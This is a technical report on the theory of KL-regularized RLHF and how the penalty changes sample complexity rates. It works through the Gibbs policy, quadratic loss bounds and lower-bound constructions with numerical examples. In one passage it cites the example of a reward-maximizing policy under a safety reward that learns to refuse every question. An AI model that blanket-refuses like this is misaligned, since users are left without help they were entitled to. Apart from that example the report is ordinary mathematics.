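# How KL regularization changes sample complexity rates in RLHF theory

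## RLHF as a bandit problem with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to human judgments. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, collect people's ratings or comparisons of its responses, and train it to give responses that people would rate more highly. The standard method also subtracts a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

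Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version of RLHF that much later work follows. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by about 40 contractors. They then had labelers rank several responses to the same prompt, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.

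Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so it matters how many RLHF needs. Learning theorists study this number in a simplified model of RLHF and have found that the KL penalty affects it.

### Prompts, responses and rewards

The simplified model is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines sees only what the chosen machine pays. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment as a bandit environment, which presents a random prompt, takes one response, returns one reward, and ends the episode.

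The problem is a *contextual* bandit because the best response depends on the prompt. The context is a prompt x drawn from a fixed distribution. The action is a whole response y, which counts as a single choice even if it is hundreds of tokens long. The learner does not know the reward function r(x, y), which gives the true average quality of response y to prompt x, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

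A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y given a prompt x, so a language model is a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before RLHF. The learner knows π_ref and can sample from it freely.

### Scores and comparisons

The learner receives information about r in one of two forms. One is a numerical score that a labeler gives to a single response, which the theory treats as the true reward plus noise. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, where labelers score each response on five attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. Responses to mathematics problems with a known answer can also be scored this way, as 0 or 1.

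With pairwise preferences, the labeler reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. To connect such labels to a reward function, most of the literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. With a reward difference of 1, the better response wins 73% of the time, and with a difference of 3 it wins about 95%. The learner then uses maximum likelihood to look for the reward function under which the observed labels were most probable.

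A single label is noisy. The labelers who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The theory also assumes independent labels, whereas each of these labelers ranked four to nine responses at once, producing 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found these comparisons so strongly correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit. A ranking of nine responses is therefore worth much less than 36 independent samples.

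Comparisons carry no information about the absolute level of reward, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this shift also leaves the best policy under the KL penalty unchanged. The score and Bradley–Terry comparison settings therefore share a policy objective and differ only in how the learner estimates the reward (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026, *When Greedy Sampling Explores*).

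### The regularized objective

That objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger β means stronger regularization. The divergence itself is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

again with responses from π. This is the *reverse* KL divergence, and its direction matters. A policy that drops a response which the reference policy gave half the time, and keeps the rest in proportion, pays log 2, or about 0.69. A policy that always gives a response which had one chance in a million pays about 13.8. If the reference policy could never produce the response at all, the divergence is infinite. In this model RLHF can only reweight what the original model was already able to write.

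Practitioners add the KL penalty because they do not trust the learned reward on every response. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves the variety of the output. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety reward, where a policy that only maximizes the reward tends to refuse every question.

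The theory instead puts the *true* reward into J and treats J, penalty included, as the objective. A policy can come very close to the best possible J while earning noticeably less reward than another policy. Whether J is the right objective is therefore a separate question from how fast a learner can maximize it.

### The Gibbs policy

One attraction of J is that its maximizer has a closed form. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both terms of the objective fit under one logarithm:

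J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one over the responses. Let Z be their sum, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* into the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the maximum value is β log Z. Researchers call π* the Gibbs policy, after the distribution of the same form in statistical physics.

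Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and the reference policy gives A the highest probability and C the lowest.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π_ref | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.370 | 0 | 0.370 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 1 | 0.489 | 0.330 | 0.181 | 0.444 | 0.039 | 0.405 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 2.166 | 0.772 |

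At β = 1, the optimal policy stays close to the reference policy, and A is still the most common response even though it has the lowest reward. At β = 0.1, the response is almost always C. The odds of C against A rise by a factor of exp(0.8/β), which is 2.2 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.1, so how far the policy moves from the reference depends on the size of reward differences relative to β.

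The example also shows that how close a policy is to optimal depends heavily on β. A policy that always answers C earns the full reward of 1. Its J is only 0.002 below the best at β = 0.1 but 1.7 below at β = 1, where the unchanged reference policy is only 0.035 below.

For a language model, Z is infeasible to compute directly because it is a sum over every possible response. Zhao and colleagues, like Xiong and colleagues before them, therefore assume an oracle that returns the Gibbs policy for any reward function the learner supplies. Their results cover the number of labels needed but not the amount of computation.

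### β and η

Much of the theoretical literature writes η for 1/β, so the penalty becomes η⁻¹ KL(π‖π_ref), the Gibbs policy becomes proportional to π_ref exp(ηr), and a larger η means a weaker penalty. Zhao and colleagues call η "the KL-regularization coefficient", even though η⁻¹ multiplies the penalty. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls η⁻¹ the regularization intensity in the text but η the regularization coefficient in a table caption. Xiong and colleagues use η for β itself, so a larger η in their paper means a stronger penalty.

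This report writes the KL coefficient as β, following Ouyang and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues. Some papers use η = 1/β instead. A bound that grows like η/ε in those papers becomes 1/(βε) here, and a condition that η be small becomes a condition that β be large.

### Measuring what the learner has achieved

The learner collects labels, estimates the reward and outputs a policy π̂. The policy's error is the **regularized gap**, J(π*) − J(π̂). By the formula for J above, this gap equals β · KL(π̂‖π*) averaged over prompts. The **sample complexity** is the number of labels needed to bring the gap below a target ε with high probability. It is measured in the worst case over a class of problems, so an upper bound requires one algorithm that succeeds on every problem in the class, and a lower bound must hold for every algorithm.

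Theorists distinguish two ways of collecting the labels. In **offline** learning, the learner gets a fixed dataset. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, make the common assumption that the responses in it came from the reference policy, so what the learner can find out depends on which responses that policy tends to give. In **online** learning, the learner picks new responses in each round and gets labels for them. Commercial practice often mixes the two. Xiong and colleagues cite LLaMA 2, whose developers began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept adding new ones from newer versions of the model.

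Online learning algorithms are usually judged by their **regret**, the sum of the gaps of all the policies played over T rounds. A regret bound gives a sample complexity bound, because a policy chosen uniformly at random from the T rounds has an expected gap equal to the regret divided by T. If regret is of order √T, the expected gap is of order 1/√T, so reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. If regret is of order log T, it takes about 1/ε rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

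An online learner that maximizes reward without a KL penalty has to try responses that currently look bad. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) give an example with two options in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. One always yields a reward of 1/2, and the other yields 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. If a learner tries each option once and then always chooses the one with the higher average reward, there is a 1/4 chance that the better option yields 0 on its first try and is never chosen again. The learner's expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

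If the reward function could be anything, labels on some prompts would give no information about rewards on other prompts. The learner therefore works with a restricted class of candidate reward functions, such as those a given neural network can represent. **Realizability** is the assumption that this class contains the true reward function. It is a strong assumption about human judgment, and most of the results depend on it.

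Searching a larger class of reward functions takes more labels. If the class is finite, the bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of functions in it. For infinite classes, the bounds use the **covering number** instead, which is the smallest number of functions needed so that every member of the class is within a chosen distance of one of them at every prompt and response. Suppose there is one prompt with three responses, and each reward is between 0 and 1. Ten values per response are enough to come within 0.05 of any reward, so the covering number at that distance is 10³ = 1,000, and its logarithm is about 6.9. In general, the logarithm grows roughly with the number of free parameters, so it is a reasonable measure of the reward model's size.

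### Why plain reward takes 1/ε² samples

Without the KL penalty, only expected reward counts. If a prompt has two responses whose mean scores differ by ε, the best policy always gives the better one. The average of n noisy scores typically differs from the true mean by about 1/√n, so the learner cannot tell the responses apart until 1/√n falls below ε, which takes about 1/ε² scores. With fewer scores, its choice is little better than a guess, and choosing the wrong response lowers expected reward by ε.

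Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that no decision rule does better. Suppose that a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, and that someone must say which after n flips, with 99% reliability in both cases. The proof uses the KL divergence, here purely as a tool and with no connection to any penalty:

1. One flip of the biased coin and one flip of the fair coin have a divergence of at most 2ε².
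2. Divergences of independent flips add up, so n flips have a divergence of at most 2nε².
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that a rule answers "biased" can then differ by at most ε√n between the two coins.

For a rule to be 99% reliable, those probabilities must differ by at least 0.98. With 1/(4ε²) flips or fewer, they differ by at most 1/2, so the rule needs more flips than that. The bound is 25 flips for a coin that lands heads 55% of the time (ε = 0.1) and 2,500 for one that lands heads 50.5% of the time. These bounds are loose, and a normal approximation gives requirements of about 2,200 and 220,000 flips. But the bound scales correctly with ε, since a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many flips to detect.

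The same limit applies to preference labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by a small ε wins a comparison with probability about 1/2 + ε/4, so each label is again like a flip of a slightly biased coin. With K responses instead of two, Slivkins shows that finding the best one takes on the order of K/ε² samples, and the corresponding regret over T rounds is of order √(KT).

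These are worst-case figures, and algorithms can do better on easy problems. If the best response beats every other by a wide margin, standard algorithms reach regret of order log T even without a KL penalty. But the constant factor scales as one over the margin, so it grows without limit as the margin shrinks. Logarithmic regret was therefore already known in bandit theory, but it is harder to get a rate faster than 1/ε² that holds however close together the rewards are.

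There is reason to hope for a faster rate. Foster and Rakhlin distinguish *slow rates*, where the error falls like 1/√n, from *fast rates*, where it falls like 1/n. Estimating a reward function under realizability is a fast-rate problem because the mean *squared* error of the estimate falls like 1/n. Maximizing plain reward cannot benefit from this, because a wrong choice loses reward in proportion to the error itself, not its square.

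Xiong and colleagues analysed the objective with the KL penalty in 2023, largely with the tools of ordinary bandit theory, and their guarantees kept the 1/ε² form. Zhao and colleagues asked whether the problem itself required this rate or whether it came only from the method of proof. The three-response example shows that changing the objective from expected reward to J changes which policy is best. Zhao and colleagues proved that it also changes how many labels a learner needs to find that policy, reducing the number to about 1/ε for small enough ε.

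## Why the penalty makes the loss quadratic in the reward error

A small error in the estimated rewards can completely change a policy that only maximizes reward, but it changes a Gibbs policy only slightly. Suppose that two responses have true rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, that the learner estimates the second to be better by 0.01, and that the reference policy gives each half the time. Without a penalty, the learner always gives the second response and loses 0.01. With a penalty and β = 0.1, the best policy gives the first response 52.5% of the time, and the learner's policy gives it 47.5% of the time. Both policies are equally far from the reference policy, so they have the same KL penalty. The learner loses only 0.0005, because it has moved 5 percentage points of probability to a response that is worse by 0.01.

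Doubling the reward error would move about twice as much probability between responses, and it could reverse the order of two responses whose rewards are twice as far apart, so the loss would be about four times as large. The loss grows quadratically with the error for any number of responses, which produces the 1/ε rate.

### The regularized gap as a KL divergence

Rewriting the objective in terms of the Gibbs policy π* gave J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*) earlier. The last term is zero when π = π*, so the regularized gap of any policy π is

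**J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π*).**

The gap measures a policy's distance from the best policy, not from the reference policy as the penalty in J does. In the earlier three-response example, the best policy at β = 1 gives response C with probability 0.181. A policy that always answers C has a divergence of log(1/0.181) = 1.71 from the best policy, which matches the gap of 1.7 found there.

The identity is older than the theory of RLHF. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) traces it to Nachum et al. (2017) and Mei et al. (2020).

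### From reward error to loss

Let r̂ be the learner's estimate of the reward and Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) its error on response y. The learner outputs π̂, the Gibbs policy for r̂. We can find the loss by introducing the error gradually. For each γ between 0 and 1, let π_γ be the Gibbs policy for the reward r + γΔ, so that π₀ is the best policy and π₁ = π̂. Let E_γ and Var_γ be the mean and variance over responses drawn from π_γ.

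1. The Gibbs formula gives log[ π_γ(y) / π*(y) ] = γΔ(y)/β − A(γ), where A(γ) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. Averaging this over π_γ and multiplying by β gives the gap of π_γ, which is L(γ) = γ E_γ[Δ] − β A(γ).
3. The derivative of A(γ) is E_γ[Δ]/β, and the derivative of E_γ[Δ] is Var_γ(Δ)/β.
4. Differentiating L(γ) produces the term E_γ[Δ] twice with opposite signs. After they cancel, the derivative of L is γ Var_γ(Δ)/β.

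At γ = 0 this derivative is zero, so the first small part of the error costs almost nothing. The loss starts at zero, and by the mean value theorem its final value L(1) equals its derivative at some γ between 0 and 1. Since γ is at most 1 and a variance is at most the mean square,

**J(π*) − J(π̂) = γ Var_γ(Δ)/β ≤ (1/β) · E_γ[Δ²].**

With many prompts, one averages L over the prompts before applying the mean value theorem.

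Zhao and colleagues derive this inequality, their central lemma, by differentiating with respect to the error on each response. The printed lemma also includes an equality that omits the factor γ, which does appear in their proof, but the omission does not affect the inequality.

The bound uses an *intermediate policy* π_γ, whose reward lies between the true reward and the estimate. The learner cannot sample from π_γ because it depends on the unknown true reward, so a guarantee also requires the labelled data to cover the responses that π_γ gives.

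When Δ is small compared with β, all the policies between π* and π̂ are nearly the same, and so are their variances. Adding up the derivative γ Var(Δ)/β from γ = 0 to γ = 1 then gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ Var(Δ) / (2β).

Liu proves that if the largest and smallest errors differ by at most β, the loss is at most 0.72 · Var(Δ)/β, where the variance is taken under the learner's policy. If they differ by at most β/5, the factor 0.72 falls to 0.54, and it approaches 1/2 as the errors shrink. Liu also tested the constant 1/(2β) in simulated problems with several decision steps, where the errors are in the estimated value of each action. With a million samples per action in each state, the measured losses on seven problems were within 2.1% of the prediction.

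Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the policy or the variance, but it can change the mean square. If r̂ is too high by 0.3 for every response, the loss is zero but the mean-square bound is 0.09/β, so it is best to subtract any such constant from Δ before using that bound.

### The older first-order analysis

Xiong and colleagues began with a different decomposition of the same gap. Let Ĵ be the regularized objective with the estimated reward in place of the true one. Adding and subtracting the estimated reward gives

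J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] + Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂).

The learner's policy maximizes Ĵ, so by the identity above, with r̂ as the reward, Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) equals −β · KL(π*‖π̂). This formula is exact. The bound becomes first-order in the steps that follow, which Zhao and colleagues set out in their review of earlier work:

1. Drop −β · KL(π*‖π̂), which is never positive.
2. Bound each of the two remaining averages by the average *absolute* error.
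3. Replace the averages over π̂ and π* by averages over π_ref, at the cost of a factor C, the largest ratio between any policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's.
4. Bound the mean absolute error by the square root of the mean squared error.

The result is J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2C · √E_ref[Δ²], which is proportional to the size of the error instead of its square.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, attribute the slow rate to the cancellation of the KL terms, after which the analysis makes no use of their curvature. But dropping the KL term in step 1 does little damage by itself. Because log(π̂/π*) is Δ/β plus a constant, the two averages satisfy

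E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] = β · KL(π̂‖π*) + β · KL(π*‖π̂).

For small errors, the two divergences are nearly equal, so step 1 only about doubles the bound. Step 2 makes the bound first-order in the error. The two averages are of the same quantity under similar policies, so they would nearly cancel, but taking absolute values prevents the cancellation.

In a simple example, two responses are equally good, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 0.1. The estimated reward is 0.01 too high for one response and 0.01 too low for the other, so the estimated difference is wrong by 0.02. The best policy gives each response half the time, while the learner gives the overrated one with probability 0.55. The loss is 0.1 · KL(π̂‖π*), or about 0.0005. Dropping the KL term raises the bound to 0.001, and taking absolute values raises it to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, forty times the true loss.

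The same calculation for other errors shows how the bounds scale:

| Error in the estimated difference | True loss | Var(Δ)/(2β) | E[Δ²]/β | First-order bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1 |

Reducing the error from 0.02 to 0.002 makes the true loss a hundred times smaller but the first-order bound only ten times smaller. When the error is 1, ten times β, the quadratic bound is worse than the first-order one. The quadratic bound is always valid, but it is tighter than the first-order bound only when the errors are not large compared with β.

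The offline algorithm of Xiong and colleagues makes the cancellation even harder to keep. It uses *pessimism*, which means lowering each reward estimate by its uncertainty, so that with high probability no estimate is too high. E_π̂[Δ] is then negative, and the analysis drops it. The remaining term, −E_π*[Δ], is the average amount by which the estimates fall short under the best policy. Xiong and colleagues bound this by twice the average uncertainty. In one version of their theorem they keep the term −β · KL(π*‖π̂), but it is second-order, so it cannot change the order of a bound whose main part is first-order.

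Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that when the reward is a linear function of known features, the uncertainty term in that bound cannot fall faster than 1/√n, so evaluating the bound more carefully would not have given the fast rate. The 1/ε² rate therefore came from the method of proof rather than from the problem itself.

### From squared error to the two rates

To turn these bounds into sample complexities, we need to know how fast the reward error shrinks with the number of labels, n. Zhao and colleagues use least squares to fit a reward function from the class to numerical scores. Their argument that the mean squared error is of order 1/n has three steps.

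The chosen function fits the scores at least as well as the true reward does. Expanding the squares turns this into the inequality

Σ Δ(yᵢ)² ≤ 2 Σ Δ(yᵢ) · (noise in score i).

The noise has mean zero, so most of the right-hand side cancels. With high probability it is at most of order √(log N · Σ Δ(yᵢ)²), where N is the covering number of the reward class. Dividing both sides by √(Σ Δ(yᵢ)²) and squaring shows that Σ Δ(yᵢ)² is at most of order log N.

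The total squared error on the n sampled responses therefore does not grow with n, so the average is of order (log N)/n. Zhao and colleagues show that the average error is of the same order on new responses from the policy that produced the data. For preference labels, maximum likelihood also gives a squared error of order 1/n in the estimated reward differences, but with a larger constant.

Both analyses can use the same estimate. Leaving out constants and coverage factors:

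- By the second-order bound, the gap is at most (log N)/(βn), so reaching accuracy ε takes about **(log N)/(βε)** labels.
- By the first-order bound, the gap is at most √((log N)/n), so reaching accuracy ε takes about **(log N)/ε²** labels.

With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the factor multiplying log N is 10,000 in the second-order bound and 1,000,000 in the first-order bound. Both bounds can apply to the same labels and learned policy, so only the proven guarantee differs. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on β and ε as the second-order bound, for small enough ε.

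### What strong convexity means here

Papers on this subject often attribute the fast rate to the strong convexity of the KL penalty. A function is strongly convex with modulus m if it lies above each of its tangents by at least m/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. The definition depends on the choice of distance, which here is *total variation* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. TV equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for single responses.

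Zhao, Ji and colleagues use the fact that KL(π‖π_ref), as a function of π, is strongly convex with modulus 1 in total variation. Expected reward is linear in π and has no curvature. The objective J, which subtracts β times the divergence from the expected reward, is therefore strongly *concave* with modulus β. The modulus is in fact at least 4β, because Pinsker's inequality gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π*) ≥ 2β · TV(π, π*)².

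The reference policy has no effect on this curvature. *Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Fontaine, Berthet and Perchet, 2018) splits the divergence into Σ π(y) log π(y) and −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y). All the curvature comes from the first sum, because the second, where π_ref appears, is linear in π.

By itself, strong concavity gives a *lower* bound on the loss, since a policy far from the best one must lose a lot. It leads to an upper bound because it also limits how far a reward error can move the policy. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest values of Δ. The sum of the two divergences in the previous formula gives

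4β · TV(π̂, π*)² ≤ E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] ≤ R · TV(π̂, π*).

The learner's policy is therefore within R/(4β) of the best policy in total variation. The regularized gap is no larger than the middle quantity, so it is at most R²/(4β). In the example with two equally good responses, R is 0.02, so the distance is at most 0.05 and the gap is at most 0.001. Their actual values are 0.0498 and 0.0005.

Without the penalty, J is linear in the policy, so the best policy can jump from one response to another when a small error changes which one has the higher estimated reward. A smaller β brings the problem closer to this case, which is why β appears in the denominator of the bound.

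### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that the learner outputs the exact Gibbs policy for its estimated reward, because the cancellation depends on the form of that policy. If training stops early, or if the network cannot represent the Gibbs policy, the gap also includes a loss from imperfect optimization, which more labels do not remove. In the three-response example, a learner that knew every reward exactly but always answered C would still have a gap of 1.7 at β = 1. Zhao and colleagues suggest approximating the Gibbs policy by methods such as rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference policy and is more likely to keep those with higher estimated reward, but their theorems treat the policy as exact.

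Although the second-order bound holds for any reward estimate, the 1/n rate for the squared error requires the class of candidate reward functions to contain the true one. If no function in the class matches human judgments, the estimate approaches the best available approximation and its error stops shrinking. For example, if the estimated reward difference between two equally good responses is permanently wrong by 0.1, then at β = 0.1 the gap stays near 0.011 no matter how many labels the learner collects. The quadratic bound still helps, because a small permanent error causes a much smaller permanent loss.

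J, the regularized objective with the true reward, measures the learner's success. A small reward error generally changes both expected reward and the KL penalty in proportion to its size, but these changes cancel to first order in J because π* maximizes J. Suppose one response is truly better by 0.1 but the learner estimates the difference at 0.08, again with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy. The learner gives the better response 69.0% of the time instead of 73.1%. Expected reward falls by 0.0041 and the penalty falls by 0.0037, so J falls by only 0.0004. The loss in expected reward alone is ten times as large, and it shrinks in proportion to the error rather than its square.

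### Fast rates for regularized bandits before RLHF

The idea that a curved penalty speeds up learning in bandit problems is older than its use in RLHF theory. In 2017, Berthet and Perchet proved slow and fast rates for regularized bandits without contexts. Fontaine and colleagues extended the work to contextual bandits a year later, motivated in part by the example of an online advertiser who wants to improve on a handcrafted policy without moving too far from it. Their penalties included the KL divergence from a known policy and negative entropy, which corresponds to a uniform reference policy.

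Fontaine and colleagues model a context as a point in a d-dimensional cube and assume that the average loss of each action varies smoothly with the context. Their algorithm divides the cube into small bins and treats each bin as a separate bandit problem. At each step, it estimates how using each action slightly more often would change the regularized loss, allows for uncertainty, and chooses the action that looks best. They evaluate the algorithm by the regularized loss of the overall frequencies with which it chooses each action, whereas the RLHF papers evaluate the policy that the learner outputs.

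With a convex penalty that need not be strongly convex, the estimation error in a bin falls roughly like 1/√T over T rounds. Strong convexity improves this to roughly 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the best policy gives every action a probability bounded away from zero. It also makes the error from treating all contexts in a bin alike quadratic. For one-dimensional contexts and the smoothest losses in the model of Fontaine and colleagues, the total error improves from about T^(−1/3) to about T^(−2/3), so the number of samples needed for accuracy ε falls from about 1/ε³ to about 1/ε^1.5. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent as their fast rate.

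Fontaine and colleagues' bound depends much more heavily on the penalty coefficient β than the later bounds do. With an entropy penalty, it contains a factor of K·exp(1/β) for K actions, which is about 66,000 for three actions at β = 0.1. They warn that the constant can be arbitrarily large. They also simulated three actions at β = 0.1 for between 1,000 and 100,000 rounds. The measured error stayed roughly proportional to the predicted fast rate throughout, which suggests that the large factor comes from the proof and not from the problem.

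Zhao and colleagues describe their result as the first 1/ε sample complexity for KL-regularized contextual bandits. The benefit of curvature was already known, and Liu notes that a 2023 remark by Tiapkin and colleagues implies a 1/ε rate for problems with several decision steps. The advance by Zhao and colleagues was to prove the rate for general classes of reward functions, including those used to model RLHF, without dividing the prompts into bins. They also replaced the exponential dependence on 1/β with a factor of 1/β in the leading term.

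## When the rate is 1/ε and when it returns to 1/ε²

Leaving out coverage factors, the second-order bound gives a sample complexity of about (log N)/(βε) and the first-order bound gives about (log N)/ε². Both hold for the same learned policy, so the smaller of the two is the better guarantee. Zhao and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the smaller one by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For any ε below 1/256, any β below 1/4 and any algorithm, they construct a problem on which the algorithm needs at least on the order of

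**min{ 1/(βε), 1/ε² } · log N**

labels to bring the regularized gap down to ε, where N is the covering number of the reward class at distance ε. They prove the same bound for preference labels under the Bradley–Terry model.

The first term, 1/(βε), is smaller than 1/ε² only when ε is below β. The penalty then reduces the number of labels by a factor of β/ε, which is 10 when ε is a tenth of β and falls to 1 as ε approaches β. When ε is above β, the rate is 1/ε², as it is for reward without the penalty. Liu combines the two cases as 1/(ε · max{ε, β}).

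### Two responses and an unknown winner

One calculation produces both rates. Suppose a prompt has two responses whose rewards differ by d, and the reference policy gives each half the time. A learner with no information about which is better can hedge by doing the same.

The cost of hedging follows from the formula for the best value of J, which is β log Z. Let the rewards be d and 0. The hedging policy equals the reference policy, so it pays no penalty and its J is the average reward, d/2. For the best policy, Z is (e^(d/β) + 1)/2. The difference is

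β log[ (e^(d/β) + 1)/2 ] − d/2 = **β log cosh( d/(2β) )**,

where cosh v is the average of e^v and e^(−v).

Favouring one response does not help in the worst case. Liu adds a policy's loss when the first response is better to its loss when the second is better. This sum is smallest for the even split, where it is twice the hedging loss, so every policy's loss is at least the hedging loss in one of the two cases.

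For small v, log cosh v is about v²/2, and for large v it is about v − log 2. Hedging therefore costs about d²/(8β) when d is far below β and about d/2 when d is far above β. At β = 0.1 the values are:

| Reward difference d | Best policy's probability of the better response | Cost of hedging | d²/(8β) | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
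| 0.4 | 98.2% | 0.133 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 0.431 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the best policy is itself nearly even between the two responses, so an even split loses very little. In the last row, the penalty barely affects which response the best policy gives, so an even split loses d about half the time, much as it would without a penalty.

### How large a difference can stay hidden

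With n labels, the learner can reliably identify the better response only if d is large enough. Suppose each label is 0 or 1 and the two responses have mean rewards (1 + d)/2 and (1 − d)/2. By the earlier argument for biased coins, the probability of any event after n labels differs between the two cases by at most about d√n. If d = 1/(2√n), that difference is at most about 1/2. The learner's expected gap in the worse case is then at least about half the gap from hedging.

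Half the loss from hedging at this d is about 1/(64βn) when d is far below β, and about 1/(8√n) when d is far above β. Setting each equal to ε and solving for n gives about 1/(64βε) labels in the first case and 1/(64ε²) in the second. These two rates in the lower bound differ only because log cosh is quadratic near zero and linear further out.

The hardest problem for a learner with n labels has a reward difference d of order 1/√n, which shrinks as n grows. The labels would usually reveal the better response if d were much larger, and choosing the worse response would lose less reward if d were much smaller.

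A learner can match both rates in this example. Let R be the error in its estimate of the reward difference. By the strong convexity argument, its Gibbs policy is within R/(4β) of the best policy in total variation, and the gap is at most R times that distance. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the gap is at most the smaller of R and R²/(4β). With n labels, R is typically of order 1/√n, which gives the same two rates. If R equals d, this upper bound is between two and about three times the hedging cost for every β.

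The learner does not need to know which case applies, because it outputs the Gibbs policy for its estimate in both. Knowing the case is also unnecessary when the penalty uses the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π). *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) shows that one learned policy has both guarantees in that setting, and the paper's lower bound for two responses also changes form when β is of order 1/√n.

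### From two responses to a class of reward functions

To bring in the factor log N, Zhao and colleagues repeat the two-response problem across M equally likely prompts. At each prompt one response has reward 1/2 + c and the other has 1/2, and the better response at one prompt gives no hint about the better response at another. T labels provide about T/M labels per prompt, so the learner needs M times as many labels as for a single prompt. There are 2^M possible reward functions, which makes log N equal to M log 2. (The printed proof sets N itself equal to M, but the theorem needs the logarithm.)

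The proof chooses the reward difference c according to ε:

- If ε is below β/64, they set c = 8√(βε). Hedging then costs several times ε, and the learner needs at least M/(2048βε) labels.
- If ε is above β/64, they set c = 64ε. Hedging again costs several times ε, and the learner needs on the order of M/ε² labels.

The proof requires c < 1/4, which the conditions ε < 1/256 and β < 1/4 ensure in both cases. In the first case, the argument also works for larger β, provided that ε < 1/(1024β).

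The theorem's constants are loose. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, 1/(βε) is 10,000, but the proof shows only that the learner needs about 5 labels per prompt. The theorem establishes how the number of labels needed scales with ε and β, but it gives a poor estimate of that number.

It also leaves out the number of responses. Ji, Zhao and colleagues point out that the factor log N in this construction comes entirely from the number of prompts, so with one prompt only 1/(βε) remains. They improve this to K/(βε) for one prompt with K responses. When the penalty is strong and the reference policy is uniform, every good policy gives each response a probability of about 1/K. A mistake about a single response then adds only about d²/(βK) to the loss, so a problem with one uncertain response is too easy to give the improved bound. Their construction makes about half of the responses uncertain, so the small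 losses add up.

### Where the two rates meet

Suppose the target is ε = 0.01. This is just outside the range of the theorem by Zhao and colleagues, but the two-response calculation covers it. Without a penalty, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² = 10,000 labels for each unit of log N. With β = 0.1, it needs about 1/(βε) = 1,000. With β = 0.001, the formula 1/(βε) gives 100,000, which is worse than the first-order guarantee, so the requirement stays at about 10,000. At this β, the fast rate would help only if the target were finer than 0.001, and reaching that accuracy would take about a million labels.

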